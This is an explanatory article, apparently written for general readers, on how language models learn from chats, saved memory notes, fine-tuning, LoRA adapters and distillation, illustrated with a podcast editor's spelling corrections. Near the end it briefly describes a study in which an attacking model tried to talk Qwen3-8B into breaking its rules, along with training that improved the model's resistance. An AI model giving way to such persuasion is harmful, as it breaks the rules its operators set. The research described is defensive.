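*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in real chats. In one, a user asked for code using UMAP, a way of plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. A second model judged that earlier replies had contaminated 14% of GPT-5.2's answers in this way. When the researchers replaced those replies with unrelated text of the same length, the new answers were free of contamination in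 all 96 cases they retested. A second run alone might have fixed a few of these answers, but hardly all of them.

### What length does to accuracy

Length cannot explain the losses that Laban and colleagues measured, because most of their conversations fitted into 8,000 tokens. Li and colleagues tested this directly by repeating "Acknowledged" until the text was as long as the original reply, and got almost the same result as with the single word.

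Models can miss or confuse information in very long inputs. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says a 128,000-token window has "perfect recall", an impression that comes from tests in which a model has to find one sentence planted in a long text. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, argued in a July 2025 technical report that such tests are too easy. Accuracy drops significantly when the question and the planted sentence share no words, and models also struggle to notice that something is missing or to pick out one of several similar items. The podcast editor often makes these harder kinds of request, such as "find the part listeners will care about" or "go back to the second version of the opening".

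A new lesson can also make a model worse at an earlier one in the same context window. The essay describes an experiment in which a model studied Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in its context. When it moved on to Kalamang, it lost much of its ability in Manchu. An editor who teaches a model one podcast's house style and then another's in the same chat might have the same problem.

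### When to start again

If the user can now state everything the task requires, a new chat is usually the better choice. Laban and colleagues tried several ways of repeating the requirements on four of their tasks:

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The complete original request | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All the pieces as one list, in a new chat | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per message | 59.1% | 50.4% |
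| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| One piece per message, then the whole list at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |

Restating everything at the end of the old chat recovered only about half of the loss, although the model had the same list as in a new chat. This is probably because the old chat also contained the model's earlier wrong answers.

Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate the user's requirements and pasting the result into a new conversation. Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary summary raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6% to 54.7%. When another model rewrote the conversation as a complete request, using rules drawn from earlier failures, the score reached 73.9%. One rule was to take details only from the user's messages. The editor should therefore read the new brief before using it and remove anything the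 model made up.

A new chat also loses whatever was good in the old one. In Huang and colleagues' study, deleting the whole history made answers much worse, since a request like "the second reference doesn't work" makes no sense without the list of references. If half of a draft is good, the editor can paste that half into the new brief.

Sometimes nobody could write the full brief at the start. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 72 software problems and a simulated user whose way of speaking was modeled on real programmers' sessions. After each turn, a program tested the code, and the user reported what was still wrong. Twenty-two problems had a second fault, which the user raised only after the agent had fixed the first. In six of those, the original programmers had discovered the second fault while working on the first.

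| Model | Solved within 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |

Of these three models, GPT-6 Astra solved the fewest tasks on the first turn and the most by the eighth, so a single-turn test would have ranked them wrongly for a user willing to keep going. The gains don't measure learning alone, because each turn gave the agent another try as well as new information, and Wu and colleagues had no comparison group that got the extra tries without the information.

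The editor's taste in highlights is like the second fault, because the editor notices some of it only when a draft gets it wrong. For example, the editor may not realise that listeners skip openings about a guest's awards until a draft begins with one. Correcting the model in the chat makes sense while such discoveries keep coming. Once the model starts repeating mistakes that the editor has already pointed out, it makes more sense to put the discoveries into a new brief, start a fresh chat and try the brief on a held-out transcript.

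## How do saved notes carry lessons into later sessions?

An editor who pastes a brief into each new chat is doing by hand what memory features do automatically. A lesson is useful only if it gets through every stage of that process.

### Five steps for one correction

Suppose a transcript has "Catherine", the model copies it, and the editor types "No, she spells it Katharyn".

The system first has to detect that this message contains something worth saving. ChatGPT's original memory feature, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as the word "remember", according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. The editor gave no such cue, so a system like that might fix the draft and save nothing. A system that saves more freely can mistakenly turn "make this one funnier" into a standing rule.

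Next, the model writes a note. A good note would be "Katharyn, the economist on the March 3 episode, spells her name with a K and a y." "Spell Catherine as Katharyn" is shorter and fits the correction equally well, but it will cause a mistake when a guest's name really is spelled Catherine. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, points out that methods for learning from experience tend to save a lesson because the model judges it correct, without separately checking that it is true.

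As notes pile up, the software merges them, and details can disappear. *Use and Disuse* (2026) presents a method for merging the notes of an agent that does chores in a simulated house. In its examples, a general lesson about using desk lamps survived repeated merging, but the place where the agent had put a remote control was lost. That may be acceptable for housework, but the spelling of a guest's name is also a specific detail. If a model condenses five spelling notes into "check guests' names carefully", it loses the spellings the editor taught it.

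Later, the software has to find the note again. If all the notes are short enough, it can simply insert them all. Otherwise it has to search, often by turning the request and each note into vectors and comparing them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the software picks the five closest notes out of 300. A request to "clean up this transcript" has little in common with a note about a K and a y, so the note could easily rank sixth, and the model would not receive it.

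Finally, the note enters the context window, where all the other text also affects the output. As in the earlier attention example, a transcript with 40 misspellings can outweigh one correction, whether the correction came from the editor a minute ago or from a file.

If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the correction would get through all five about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the name is wrong again, the editor can often tell which step failed. If the settings page has no note about Katharyn, the system never saved one or later dropped it. If the note is there but vague, the writing or merging went wrong. ChatGPT may also list the saved information behind an answer under "Sources". Gemini has a similar label, although Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says it sometimes appears by mistake. If the right note is listed but the name is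 still wrong, the model probably received the note and failed to apply it.

### What today's assistants save

ChatGPT has moved away from individual notes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that the software keeps updating and users can correct by typing into it. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories. The list may be safer for a detail such as a spelling, because OpenAI says the summary gives a high-level view and can leave things out.

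Claude now keeps notes in short files, one per topic, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes. Claude adds to these files during a chat, and the user can edit or delete them. The editor could open the file on guests, fix one line, and expect Claude to use the correction in every later conversation. An older version of Claude's memory, which a few organisations still have, summarises conversations every 24 hours, so a correction might not take effect until the next day. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, paying users can also ask Claude to search old chats, which helps when a lesson was never saved as a note. Claude will not save some kinds of information even on request, including criminal history, so the editor of a true-crime podcast might have to repeat certain facts in every chat.

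Gemini users can type in information for it to remember or ask it in conversation to remember something. Google's examples include "Remember that I don't own a car". Gemini can also draw on past chats and connected services such as Gmail. Google says Gemini determines for each request whether any of this information would help, so the editor can't be sure it will use a given instruction.

Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) announced that Meta AI could remember details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a newer agent that can, for example, remember friends' dietary restrictions before sending out dinner invitations, and users can tell it to forget things. El Khyat (2026), in *Meta's new AI wants to remember everything you tell it*, reports that Meta added "active memory" in October with its Muse Wonder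 models. Such notes can cover people who never agreed to be included. Booth (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, found that Muse's internal instructions have it map users' contacts, including those who do not use Muse; for a podcast editor, those contacts would include the guests.

Users can also skip the first three steps and write the text themselves. In ChatGPT, they can do this with custom instructions, which OpenAI distinguishes from memory that develops across conversations. Programmers do the same with instruction files. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and several other coding agents look for AGENTS.md. A skill file holds instructions for one type of job, such as formatting a transcript. The harness initially shows the model only the skill's name and description, and the model opens the rest when a job seems to need it. This saves space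 in the model's context, but the model may not open a useful skill if its description is badly worded.

The providers' evidence that memory works comes mostly from their own tests. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that recall of facts rose from 67.9% in OpenAI's 2025 system to 82.8% in its 2026 system, and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. These are OpenAI's own figures from private tests, so they don't predict results for a podcast. Even in these tests, the newer system failed to follow a preference more than a quarter of the time, which is far less dependable than competence requires.

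### Dreaming

An agent that writes notes while it works sees only its current job, so over many sessions its notes accumulate duplicates and contradictions. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a process called dreaming to clean them up. It is available to developers who build agents on Anthropic's platform, but not to an editor who uses the ordinary Claude app. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT's background process dreaming.

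Anthropic's developer guide *Dreams* describes a procedure for revising saved notes. The developer supplies an existing set of notes and the records of 1 to 100 past sessions. Claude reads both, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries, and looks for patterns that no single session would reveal. For example, it might find that the editor has cut the guest's awards from the opening of nine transcripts. It then writes a new set of notes. The process usually takes minutes to hours. The old set stays unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and, if necessary, discard the new one.

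Developers can steer a dream with general instructions, such as to leave certain content unchanged. But Anthropic notes that a command to edit a particular line, like "change sentence X to Y", generally has no effect, and that developers should make such corrections directly in the finished notes. An editor could reasonably ask a dream to preserve all guests' names, but should still check the name Katharyn afterwards.

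Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests with dreaming. This is a customer's figure, published by the company selling the product. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have completed at most about 17% of the tasks without dreaming. Some of what they learned was workarounds for file types and tools. One good note can help a lot when an agent keeps failing to open a file, but teaching it an editor's taste would be harder. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, another customer credits ordinary memory with making document checks 30% faster. That is also a company figure, and it measures speed rather than accuracy.

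### What four research methods store

Researchers have tried several ways of turning experience into notes. Suppose the editor rejects the model's opening about a guest's awards, then accepts a second draft that begins with the day her first company ran out of money.

After a failed attempt, a model using Reflexion (2023) writes a short diagnosis of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) saves notes only from successes, so it would save nothing from the rejected draft. It extracts the steps that led to a good result and replaces the specific details with blanks so that the procedure can be reused for another guest.

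ReasoningBank (2025) uses both drafts and tries to save the difference in their reasoning as a short lesson, with a title and description that help the software find it later. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering, 2025) differs mainly in how it updates its notes. It adds or revises separate entries in a growing playbook one at a time, because a model can lose details when it rewrites the whole document.

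| Method | Learns from | What it might save from the two drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | A failed attempt | "I opened with awards and the editor rejected it. Next time, open with a story." |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Successful attempts | "List the stories in [transcript]. Find one where [guest] faced a setback. Start there." |
| ReasoningBank | Successes and failures | "Openings need something at stake. A list of achievements has nothing at stake." |
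| ACE | Feedback on each attempt | A new entry under "Openings": "Don't start with awards." The other entries stay the same. |

All these lessons go beyond the evidence. The editor may have liked the second draft because it was shorter, or because this guest tells stories well. If so, always looking for a setback would produce gloomy openings for guests whose best material is funny. The editor has to read the notes to catch such mistakes, because a wrong lesson can sound sensible.

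### How rewriting ruins good notes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when a model keeps rewriting its lessons. They used 19 grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI type, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 could solve all of them without notes. It then went through the same puzzles with the correct solutions available, updating its notes after each one. By the tenth round it solved only 53% of them. When it instead wrote notes on all 19 puzzles in a single update, it still solved every one, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes.

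To rule out bad luck, the researchers ran a larger test ten times, on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without notes. It solved an average of 58.5% per run without notes, 55.1% with notes from one pass through the puzzles, and 38.5% with notes from ten passes. With the ten-pass notes, it failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. Without notes, it had solved every puzzle at least once, partly because the researchers had chosen puzzles it could solve. That choice doesn't explain why the score kept falling between the first pass and the tenth.

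Notes often help at first, but the benefit can disappear as they draw on more examples. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent succeeded on 20% of tasks without memory. With procedures that Agent Workflow Memory had drawn from eight examples, it succeeded on 64%. With procedures from 128 examples, its success rate fell back to 20%. Testing the memory system only after eight examples would not have revealed this decline.

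Letting agents manage their own notes delayed the decline in some cases but didn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full freedom to inspect, revise and delete notes over 400 steps of puzzle solving:

| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
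| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

At the end, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would have done better without any. The best scores may slightly overstate how much the notes helped, because the highest of several measurements tends to include some luck. Newer models might keep better notes, although the strongest model in this group gained the least from its notes.

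Longer prompts don't fully explain the decline, since padding the context to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points. To find the cause, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and varied only what it could do when updating its notes. It scored 43.2% when it could rewrite old notes, 50% when it could only add new ones, and 64% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them. It scored 70% when it added notes without seeing the old ones, which suggests that early mistakes had been shaping later notes. With the complete records of its earlier work and no lessons, it scored 76.6%.

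Those records would be the editor's before-and-after transcripts. Agents that could choose whether to condense their records mostly kept them complete and wrote few general lessons, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything. Lessons sometimes work better. On one set of tasks involving everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE's lessons and 70% with the best selection of records. But an editor who deletes the old transcripts because the model has "learned from them" can't find out which works better, or rebuild the notes if they get worse.

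In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a text memory answered 76% of the final recall questions when it rewrote its notes and 14% when it did not. The averages come from only three histories, but the gap is far larger than the variation between them. The test measured recall, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured problem solving, and a summary may preserve facts better than it preserves a method. Rewriting can also help or hurt depending on how it is done, as the single update on 19 puzzles showed.

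Anthropic's dreaming has some of the safeguards that these experiments support, since it goes back to the original sessions and keeps the old notes. But it also reads the old notes, so if each dream starts from the last one's output, an early mistake could pass from one to the next. A cautious developer could occasionally rebuild the notes from scratch, using the best of the old sessions, and compare them with the existing notes on held-out tasks.

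### Old notes and notes in the wrong place

A saved note can become outdated before the model reads it again. In OpenAI's example, a user in Singapore asks for a dinner recommendation, flies home, and later gets suggestions for takeaways in Singapore. The podcast editor's note that "episodes run 40 minutes" might likewise become wrong when the show moves to an hour. Ding and colleagues warn that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because it matches the search better.

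One remedy is to store dates with the facts. Some research systems record when each fact holds, so a search can return the current episode length while the old one stays on record. ChatGPT's background process rewrites notes as time passes, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI reports that its score on questions where the passage of time matters rose from 52.2% to 75.1% between the 2025 and 2026 systems, so by its own measure about a quarter of the answers are still wrong. The process also works only if the model can tell that something has changed. It can infer from the date that a trip has ended, but the editor has to mention the new episode length.

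A bad note can be hard to delete completely. Ding and colleagues describe systems that remove the original entry but leave copies in summaries and search indexes. Users of consumer products face a similar problem. In Claude, deleting a conversation leaves the notes that came from it. To remove a saved memory completely from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any copies in files or connected apps. Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that holds the information, because doing only one of these leaves the other as a source.

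Other notes are still true but don't apply to the current task. Zhang and colleagues found that lessons from one household task, picking up an object and putting it somewhere, misled an agent whose next task also required cleaning the object. Repeated rewriting had removed the conditions under which the lessons held, much as "Spell Catherine as Katharyn" doesn't say which guest it refers to. In the online shop, one saved procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting that procedure raised the agent's success rate.

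Combining notes from different tasks makes this worse. On a series of 15 science tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared notes written separately for each task with notes that combined the current task with all the earlier ones. The combined notes scored 203 points lower in total and accumulated overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast. In the household simulation, separate notes for each type of task also worked better than combined notes.

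An editor with two podcasts can do something similar by giving each show its own project. ChatGPT's project-only setting stops chats inside a project from drawing on conversations outside it, and stops outside chats from drawing on the project's. Claude gives each project its own memory, but by default it also uses the user's general memory there and can bring the project's notes into chats elsewhere. To keep one show's house style out of the other's transcripts in Claude, the editor has to turn off "Use account memory" on each project's page.

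## What does fine-tuning on one user's examples change?

An editor who has kept a few months of before-and-after transcripts can fine-tune the model on them, so that it needs no note or example in its prompt. Each raw passage is an input, and the edited version is the answer the model learns to imitate.

### One training step

Fine-tuning software shows the model a raw passage and the first part of the edited version, then checks how much probability the model gives to the token the editor used next. It does this for every token and averages the results:

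L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the raw passage, yₜ is token t of the edited passage, and T is the number of tokens. L is the error that training is meant to reduce. A token the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, while one it gave a 20% chance adds 1.61.

Suppose each spelling of a name is a single token. The next word should be "Katharyn", but the model gives it a probability of 20%, "Catherine" 70%, and one other spelling 10%. The model calculates these probabilities from a score for each token. The slope of the error with respect to a score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the right one, so the three slopes are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With a step size of 1, moving against the slope raises the score of "Katharyn" by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.7 and 0.1. The probability of "Katharyn" rises to about 50%, and that of "Catherine" falls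 to about 39%.

The software changes the scores indirectly, by working backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affects them and then adjusting the weights slightly. The same weights also produce the scores for every other passage, so the change can carry over to new transcripts, including some where it is wrong. An adjustment that favours "Katharyn" for the economist may also favour it for a historian called Catherine, unless the training examples include her. Many such adjustments can also weaken unrelated abilities, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

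### How LoRA makes this cheaper

If fine-tuning changed every weight, each user would need a separate copy of the whole model. An adapter avoids this. A widely used kind, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds a small trained correction to some of the matrices, or tables of numbers, that hold the weights:

W′ = W + BA

W is the original matrix, and W′ is the one the model uses after training. B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A and B contain 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers each, so the software trains 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. B normally starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

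For an input x, the output becomes Wx + B(Ax). At rank 1, A reduces the input to a single number, and B is a fixed pattern that the model adds in proportion to that number. For example, A might detect rambling and B might push towards shorter sentences, although real adapters are rarely so easy to interpret. At rank 8, each adapted matrix has eight such pairs.

A model has many matrices, and sixty-four adapters of this size contain 4.19 million numbers in total. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) uses a private adapter with that many numbers as a point of comparison. At two bytes per number, that adapter takes up 8.4 megabytes, while a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. A company can therefore run one model for everybody and swap in each user's adapter.

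### The same lesson in the context and in the weights

Fine-tuning a model on material can lead it to different conclusions than putting the same material in its context window. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either by fine-tuning or by putting the facts in its context window.

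One set of facts described fictional celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The test gave a description and asked the model to pick the matching name from four options. The model was right almost every time when it had all the facts in its context, but after fine-tuning on them it was almost never right, which is much worse than guessing. It had learned to choose the names of other celebrities, whose descriptions had come before their names in training.

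Another test required simple inferences, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from the statements that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. Fine-tuning on the two statements did better than chance, but putting them in the context worked much better.

Fine-tuning did better in some cases. When the facts formed a connected body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, the fine-tuned model could reverse some of them, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answer. On some tests, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did better after fine-tuning than with the facts in its context. When the researchers taught an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, in-context learning worked better with few examples, but fine-tuning kept improving as the number grew. Both methods did poorly when the only fact given about a category was which larger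 category it belonged to. The model could rarely work out what followed, even with all the material in its context.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to have a language model read the facts in its context and write rephrasings, reversals and consequences to add to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked as well as in-context learning or better. For example, given "Katharyn is the economist on the March 3 episode", a model could write "The economist on the March 3 episode is Katharyn" and "If that episode's transcript says Catherine, change it." The editor should check these additions before training, because the model will learn false ones as readily as true ones.

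Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a seemingly opposite result in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They invented languages made of strings of symbols, each with its own grammar, and taught them to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They then tested whether each model gave new, correct strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. A score of 0.5 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it told them apart perfectly.

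Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. In-context learning with up to 32 examples averaged between 0.59 and 0.78, depending on the model family. Fine-tuning also beat in-context learning in most models when both used the same number of examples. When the researchers tested the models on a different grammar from the one they had taught, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only on the language closest to the one taught.

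The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of learning. Ghosh and colleagues mainly tested the model on a pattern it had already seen many times, while most of Lampinen's tests required the model to use a fact in a new way. Formatting speakers' names identically in every transcript is a repeated pattern, so it suits fine-tuning. Working out which guest a garbled name refers to is more like reversing a fact, so a note in the context is safer. Neither study included today's best models, and Ghosh and colleagues trained all the weights rather than adapters, so the size of the difference may not carry over to those models or to adapters.

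### From one adapter per user to eight numbers per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained a separate adapter for each user. They used Llama-2-7B, an open model, and LaMP, a set of tasks such as tagging films the way a particular person would. They first trained the model on other people's data to teach it the tasks. Otherwise, a personal adapter might have looked useful merely because it taught the model which tags exist.

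On film tagging, accuracy was 47.8% without personalisation and 60.0% with a personal adapter. It was 62.2% when the software instead searched the user's history and put the four most relevant films in the prompt. Combining the two methods gave 64.5%, so most of the benefit was available without training an adapter for each user.

The adapter was more useful when a new case was unlike the old ones. In another task, the model had to predict which of two papers a researcher would cite, and Tan and colleagues restricted each history to the 100 items least similar to the current question. Accuracy was 65.9% without personalisation, 68.3% with the adapter, and 62.6% with one past item in the prompt, so the irrelevant example made the model worse. The podcast editor might see the same pattern with a guest unlike any previous one.

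These users had plenty of data because the researchers chose the 100 people with the longest histories for each task. The average history ranged from 56 films in one task to 960 product reviews in another. A weekly podcast would take more than a year to produce 56 transcripts.

A hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, can reduce the amount of data each user needs. After training on many people's examples, it takes a few from a new user and produces the LoRA matrices A and B without a training run for that user. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed to run on a phone and tests it with eight examples per user. The paper scores the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a text shares with the one the user wrote.

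On Amazon reviews, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored as follows:

| Version of the model | ROUGE-1 | Users who did better than with the shared adapter |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 23.12 | – |
| One adapter shared by all users | 33.06 | – |
| Shared adapter plus the user's examples in the prompt | 32.57 | 37% |
| Adapter fine-tuned on the user's examples | 33.27 | 60% |
| Adapter generated from the user's examples | 34.08 | 77% |
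| Adapter generated from another user's examples | 31.93 | 26% |

The last row shows that the hypernetwork learned something about individuals, since the wrong person's examples made the reviews less like the user's own. But the shared adapter, which taught the model to write Amazon reviews in general, raised the score by about ten points, and personalisation added only one more. Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage because it ran for only two training steps on the eight examples.

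Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a hypernetwork relies on a new user resembling people in its training data. They expect someone with very unusual tastes to need real fine-tuning. An editor whose taste in openings makes the podcast distinctive might be such a person.

Users also change their minds, and retraining an adapter on the whole history each time takes a lot of computation. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a hypernetwork that keeps a record of each user. When a batch of new examples arrives, it updates the record and generates a new adapter without reprocessing the old examples. The stored data stays at 8.7 megabytes per user however long the history grows. With 20,000 tokens of history, retraining a personal adapter took more than 100 times as much computation as a WASP update.

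WASP raised average accuracy at predicting users' labels, such as film tags and news categories, from 55.7% to 74.2%. Putting the user's full history in the prompt gave 62.5%, and a fine-tuned personal adapter gave 64.8%. On writing tasks, ROUGE-1 rose only from 36.0 to 37.0.

Two further tests measured whether the updates helped. On Amazon reviews in chronological order, the score was 27.9 without personalisation, 32.9 with an adapter made from the first batch, and 33.6 with updates, so most of the gain came from the first batch. Updates mattered far more in a partly artificial test where users began to dislike a film genre they had liked, or the reverse. WASP got every changed preference right and kept 99.7% of the preferences that weren't in the new batch. An adapter retrained on both batches got 51% of the changed preferences right, about the same as guessing. WASP had trained on 96,000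 histories of this kind, which gave it a large advantage.

A generated adapter can improve scores without being specific to the user. Xie and colleagues measured how similar different users' adapters were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Adapters from P2P, an earlier hypernetwork, averaged 0.998, so users were getting nearly the same adapter. Adapters from WASP averaged 0.572.

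Sui and colleagues studied how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user by looking for patterns shared across adapters trained separately for different people. They found that 32 directions learned from one group of users accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with less than 1% for 32 random directions.

The LINEUP system therefore trains a bank of 32 small adapters on many people's data. A new user's history determines which adapters are candidates, and each request determines how to combine four of them. For each user, the system trains only eight values, which make a final correction and take up 16 bytes.

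LINEUP reached 64.5% accuracy on film tagging, compared with 61.9% for a private adapter and 47.0% without personalisation. It still reached 63.4% without the eight personal numbers, but only 49.7% when it chose its candidates at random instead of using the person's history. Most of the benefit therefore came from using that history to choose candidates. For 1,024 users, LINEUP needs about 151 megabytes, including the shared part, while private adapters need 8.6 gigabytes.

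So on these tasks, most users don't need a private adapter. This finding is more useful to a company than to the podcast editor, who has no access to thousands of other editors' transcripts to train the shared part on.

### Style, preferences and ability

The gains from personalisation have generally been larger for predicting a person's choices than for writing like that person. In each of these comparisons, the starting point is a model that already knows the task but not the user:

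| Study | Predicting the user's labels | Similarity to the user's writing (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, adapter only | Film tags: 47.8% → 60.0% | Tweets: 52.7 → 53.9 |
| Xie and colleagues, WASP | Average of three tasks: 55.7% → 74.2% | Average of six tasks: 36.0 → 37.0 |
| Sui and colleagues, LINEUP | Film tags: 47.0% → 64.5% | Tweets: 52.0 → 59.4 |

Part of the difference may come from the measurement. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, so a sentence in the user's style can still score badly for using a synonym. Serious errors can also have little effect on the score, since a transcript with "fifty" instead of "fifteen" differs by only one word.

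Neither column measures ability in the ordinary sense. A model that tags films as one person would has learned that person's preferences, but it may understand films no better. Choosing a good opening passage depends on both preference and ability, so an adapter trained on one editor's past choices might learn that the editor likes stories about failure, yet still be unable to recognise a good one. To test whether training improves ability, researchers need tasks whose results don't depend on one person's taste.

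### Moving notes into the weights

Games are one such task. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small models play two text games without telling them the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. After each batch of games, the model wrote notes on what it had learned. This resembles the memory systems in the previous section, except that the researchers then used distillation to put the notes into the model's weights.

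They made two copies of the model. The teacher had the notes in its context and its weights stayed fixed. The student didn't have the notes. The student responded to a position from a game, and for each token of its response the software compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to every possible next token. Training then moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The error at each token is

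D = Σ s(v) log [s(v) / t(v)]

where s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree completely. In the podcast example, suppose the teacher has a note about the spelling and gives "Katharyn" 90% and "Catherine" 10%, while the student gives them 30% and 70%. Then

D = 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03

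If training brings the student to 80% and 20%, D falls to about 0.04, and the student usually gets the name right without the note. If the note is wrong, the student learns the mistake in the same way, because the calculation doesn't check whether the teacher's answer is correct.

The student model learns from its own responses, so it gets feedback on the mistakes it makes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) introduced this form of training and applied it to mathematics problems.

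In both games, the models succeeded more often on new maps after each round of play, note-writing and training. Within a round, adding notes raised the success rate at first, but stopped helping as the notes filled the context window. Distillation raised it further. Dong and colleagues suggest that this was because the student practised on many positions that had not been used to write the notes. By the third round, one model's responses had also shrunk to about 70% of their original length, because it could reach an answer with less reasoning.

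This is better evidence of increased ability than a ROUGE score, although the games are simple and the models had at most 8 billion weights. But each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 games, and a weekly podcast would take nearly 25 years to produce 1,280 episodes. The editor could split each transcript into many passages, but a model learns less from passages of one interview than from the same number of passages from different guests.

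*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) needed far less material. The system trains an adapter on an agent's stored attempts at tasks and the reward for each, instead of distilling notes. Training happens while the agent continues to work, and the system can use each attempt in several training steps before discarding it, which helps when there are few attempts.

They tested it on 100 scenarios in which Qwen3-8B, an open model, had to obey a complicated set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model changed its tactics as its target improved. The scenarios came in five groups of 20, and the researchers measured success after training on each group:

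| Method | Success on groups not yet used for training | Success on all five groups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier scenarios in the context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Training on rewards (PPO, a standard method) | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation from written feedback | 61.2% | 75.2% |

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with access to feedback on its attempt. The method's final score of 75.2% includes scenarios used in training, so 61.2% is the better guide to how it handles new ones. That is still more than twice the score of in-context learning, which scored barely higher than no learning. These results come from one small model and one kind of task, where a program checked every answer. Without such a program, the system would need feedback from the user.

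### Models that edit their own weights

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues showed in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model can improve its weights without gradient-based training. They gave a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 its own graded answers to mathematics problems and a programming environment in which it could read and change its weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. The software blocked it from calculating gradients, so it had to work out the changes by reasoning.

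One tool let it weaken a chosen part of a matrix's output:

W′ = W − αuuᵀW

Here u is a direction, written as a vector of length 1, and α is how much to weaken the output in that direction. If W produces the output (4, 3), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the new output is (2, 3). If the model detects that a direction is active when it gets stuck repeating itself, it can weaken the output in that direction and test whether it gets stuck less often.

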